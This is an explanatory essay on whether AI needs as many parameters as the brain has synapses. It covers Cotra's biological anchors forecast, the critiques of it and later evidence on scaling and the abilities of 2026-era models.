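Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wanted to forecast "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, gave the most weight to hypotheses in which such a model does about as much computation as a human brain. The calculation reaches a number of parameters in four steps:

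1. Start with 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the brain, which is also Carlsmith's best guess, and multiply by ten because artificial designs may be less efficient. This gives 10¹⁶.
2. Assume that the model does 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time it processes an input, as typical networks do.
3. Assume that it processes 0.1 to 10 inputs per second. Cotra based this partly on how fast people speak, read and react.
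4. Multiply the two ranges to get 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, and divide 10¹⁶ by the result.

The answer is anywhere from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. For a central estimate, Cotra divided by about 30:

10¹⁶ ÷ 30 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

This is close to the number of synapses in the brain, but the agreement is weak evidence for a link because Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation starts from the number of synapses. Cotra also supported the assumption about inputs per second by treating parameters as analogous to synapses and noting how often synapses carry signals.

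The result also depends on the network's design. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters per token, so it does about 0.07 FLOP per stored parameter for each token. At the same ratio, a model that did 10¹⁶ FLOP per second at 10 tokens per second would have about 13,500 trillion parameters, 45 times Cotra's central estimate. Cotra mentioned GShard as an example of a model that uses only a small fraction of its parameters at a time, but the central estimate assumes a more conventional design.

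Cotra used model size only as an intermediate step in estimating training compute, which also depends on what Cotra called the effective horizon length. This is roughly how long a model must work on a task before its trainers can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. It is less than a second for predicting the next word but could be years for managing a long project. For the same distribution of model sizes, the median estimates of training compute with 2020 methods ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP depending on the horizon, a factor of 10 million.

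Another of Cotra's hypotheses set the number of parameters equal to the number of bytes in the human genome, as Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains. That is about 750 million parameters, 400,000 times fewer than the central estimate. The predicted size therefore depends on which biological quantity the forecaster chooses to match to parameters.

Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 scaling law had opposite effects on forecasts made with Finnveden's and Cotra's methods. In a comment on *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), Finnveden pointed out that the law made the benchmark forecasts earlier, because developers could get better results from the same compute. But it made forecasts based on a brain-sized model later, since such a model would need more training data than Cotra had assumed. These forecasts fixed the model's size in advance, so a discovery that let developers improve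 AI with less compute appeared to delay human-level AI.

### Does the brain constrain how people build AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected this use of the brain altogether in 2021. He argued that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building AI, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. The brain is a single example of how much evolution needed, using methods very different from those of engineers. It does not show how much engineers will need, and that amount falls as they learn more.

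A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. Yudkowsky thought they use computation just as differently. He also cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain does about 10 trillion operations per second and predicted that AI would match it by about 2010. Supercomputers had reached that speed by then, but human-level AI did not follow.

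Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that a brain-based estimate is more useful as a rough upper limit. He argued that by the time developers can afford to train a brain-sized model with known methods, somebody will probably have reached human-level AI that way or more cheaply. On this view, matching the brain's synapse count is sufficient, given enough training, but not necessary. Yudkowsky doubted that it was sufficient, and suspected that a GPT-style network of brain size would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level.

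Progress since then supports parts of both positions. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review by the blogger Scott Alexander, found that AI had improved mostly through more compute and steadily better algorithms, without the paradigm change Yudkowsky had expected. Language models also went far beyond GPT-3's level, although reinforcement learning and other new methods contributed.

But Cotra had greatly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. The forecast assumed they would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of how much less compute newer image-recognition networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. Because of this underestimate and some smaller errors, the forecast expected effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra compute, to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.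 Over five years the difference compounds to a factor of about 230.

Yudkowsky was therefore right in his central point that better knowledge reduces the resources AI needs, and this mattered more than Cotra had allowed. He had named mixtures of experts as the kind of technique that could change the result of the calculation, although he did not expect them to succeed. Every language model that has set a size record since late 2024 has used them.

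### Training compute instead of size

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, argued that training compute predicts ability better than the number of connections does. In his view, learning is a search for a good set of connection strengths, and the amount of searching matters more than the size of the network. A small network trained for a long time, such as a language model, can therefore reach the same ability as a large network trained for a much shorter time, such as a brain.

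For the brain, multiplying Carlsmith's best guess by about 32 years of life gives

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

GPT-3's training took about a third of that, PaLM's about 2.5 times as much, and GPT-6 Astra's about 940 times as much. By this measure, language models overtook the brain in 2022, when the largest dense model had less than 1% of the parameters needed for brain scale. Training compute fits the rapid progress of the 2020s better than parameter counts do. But PaLM was far from human-level ability, so equal training compute was not sufficient either.

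Cotra's report included a similar calculation but gave it a weight of only 5%. The calculation implied that developers in 2020 could already afford transformative AI or would be able to very soon, which seemed implausible when AI had so few major economic uses.

Compute alone can also be a poor predictor of ability. DeepMind's Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, a larger model trained with about the same compute, because Chinchilla's size and training data were better balanced. Cannell accepted that size also matters because training can find a good solution only if the network has enough connections to represent it.

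### More knowledge in fewer connections

Hinton's remark to CBS News that chatbots know far more than people do, with far fewer connections, is an objection to the idea that human-level ability requires matching the brain's synapse count. At an October 2023 panel published by the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines at MIT (CBMM, 2023), he said that digital networks can "pack a lot more knowledge into a lot fewer weights". He thought they were probably a better form of intelligence, but one that could not have evolved because it uses so much energy.

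Large language models can answer questions on more subjects than any person can because they are trained on far more text. Kimi K2, for example, was trained on about 78,000 times the number of tokens that Vegesna and colleagues estimate a person learns from. The models' broader factual knowledge therefore does not show that a parameter holds more information than a synapse, and the storage measurements discussed earlier suggest that the two have similar capacities.

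If most of the brain's synapses do work that a language model doesn't need, such as controlling muscles, matching the whole brain's synapse count may also be the wrong target. *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022) estimated that Broca's and Wernicke's areas, two cortical regions associated with language, have 400 to 700 million neurons. At 1,000 synapses per neuron, that corresponds to 400 to 700 billion parameters, about the size of PaLM.

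The assumed number of synapses per neuron looks too low. The human tissue that Shapson-Coe and colleagues reconstructed had about 9,300 synapses per neuron, which would raise the estimate to roughly 4 to 7 trillion. That is 1.3 to 2.3 times Kimi K3's total parameter count and within the range of estimates for closed models. A narrower target makes it easier to explain why language models are so capable below brain scale, but it is too narrow for general ability. A conversation about physics or a friend's troubles also draws on memory, reasoning and experience from other parts of the brain.

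### What models below brain scale could do by 2026

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that some difficult intellectual skills don't require matching the brain's synapse count. In July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath problem set. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

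AI systems have also solved problems that experts had worked on for decades. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. A computer can check its proof, as Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). A month earlier, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). Such agents are usually copies of one or a few models, so running thousands of them adds computation but no new parameters.

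OpenAI has not published these models' sizes, but estimates and guesses for recent closed models mostly range from about 1 to 10 trillion parameters. GPT-6 Astra's training compute also suggests that it is below brain scale, since training a sparse 100-trillion-parameter model well would take about 8.5 times as much compute.

The conclusion that these models are below parity assumes one parameter per synapse. At 0.1 parameters per synapse, the largest models might already have reached parity, in which case the mathematical results would no longer show that parity is unnecessary. But the models' performance would then suggest that parity is not sufficient, because they still fall well short of people in some areas.

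Research without a clear right answer is one such area. In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), two models tried to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Physical tasks are also difficult. In Artificial Analysis's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot, and the best one succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

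A model with as many parameters as a brain has synapses need not have similar abilities. Kimi K3 already has more parameters than a mouse brain has synapses. It can write software, which a mouse cannot, but it has no body and has never had to find food or escape predators. A model that matched the human brain's synapse count could also have very different strengths from a person.

None of these results shows whether a model with fewer parameters than the brain has synapses could have the full range of human abilities. But they make it unlikely that intellectual work in general requires matching that number, because mathematical research was among the skills that seemed most likely to need a human-sized brain.

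### What model size does predict

Li's tests showed that a model's size predicts well how many rare facts it can recall. A brain-scale language model trained on enough text would therefore probably recall far more of them than today's models do.

Parameter count predicts loss when models have similar designs, data and training methods. The relationship weakens when those conditions change, which is how Llama 3.3 could outscore the original GPT-4 with about 4% of its reported parameter count. Ranking models from different generations by parameter count alone can therefore put them in the wrong order.

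Brain-scale networks might also learn from less data. Hinton argued at the 2023 panel that people exaggerate humans' advantage in learning efficiency by comparing an experienced student with an untrained network. He said a trained language model can pick up a new task from a few examples almost as efficiently as the student. But the model must first train on trillions of tokens, so humans still need less data overall.

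Gwern (2024) suggests in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that the brain's size may explain this difference. In this account, the brain has far more connections than it needs to fit its experience, and it learns by making large adjustments from a small but varied set of examples. Such a network would perform poorly for much of its training and memorise little, but would eventually find general rules that work in unfamiliar situations. Language models have fewer connections and learn by making smaller adjustments from vastly more text, which may be why they know so much but still make mistakes that a person would not.

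Gwern thinks the idea is probably wrong but proposes a test. Developers could train models with several trillion parameters for relatively few steps, making unusually large adjustments to the parameters at each step, and then check whether they handle arithmetic and deliberately misleading images better than ordinary models do. If they did, extra parameters would help for a reason that today's scaling laws do not capture, and the brain's high synapse count would be a better clue to human-like learning than smaller models' success at mathematics suggests.
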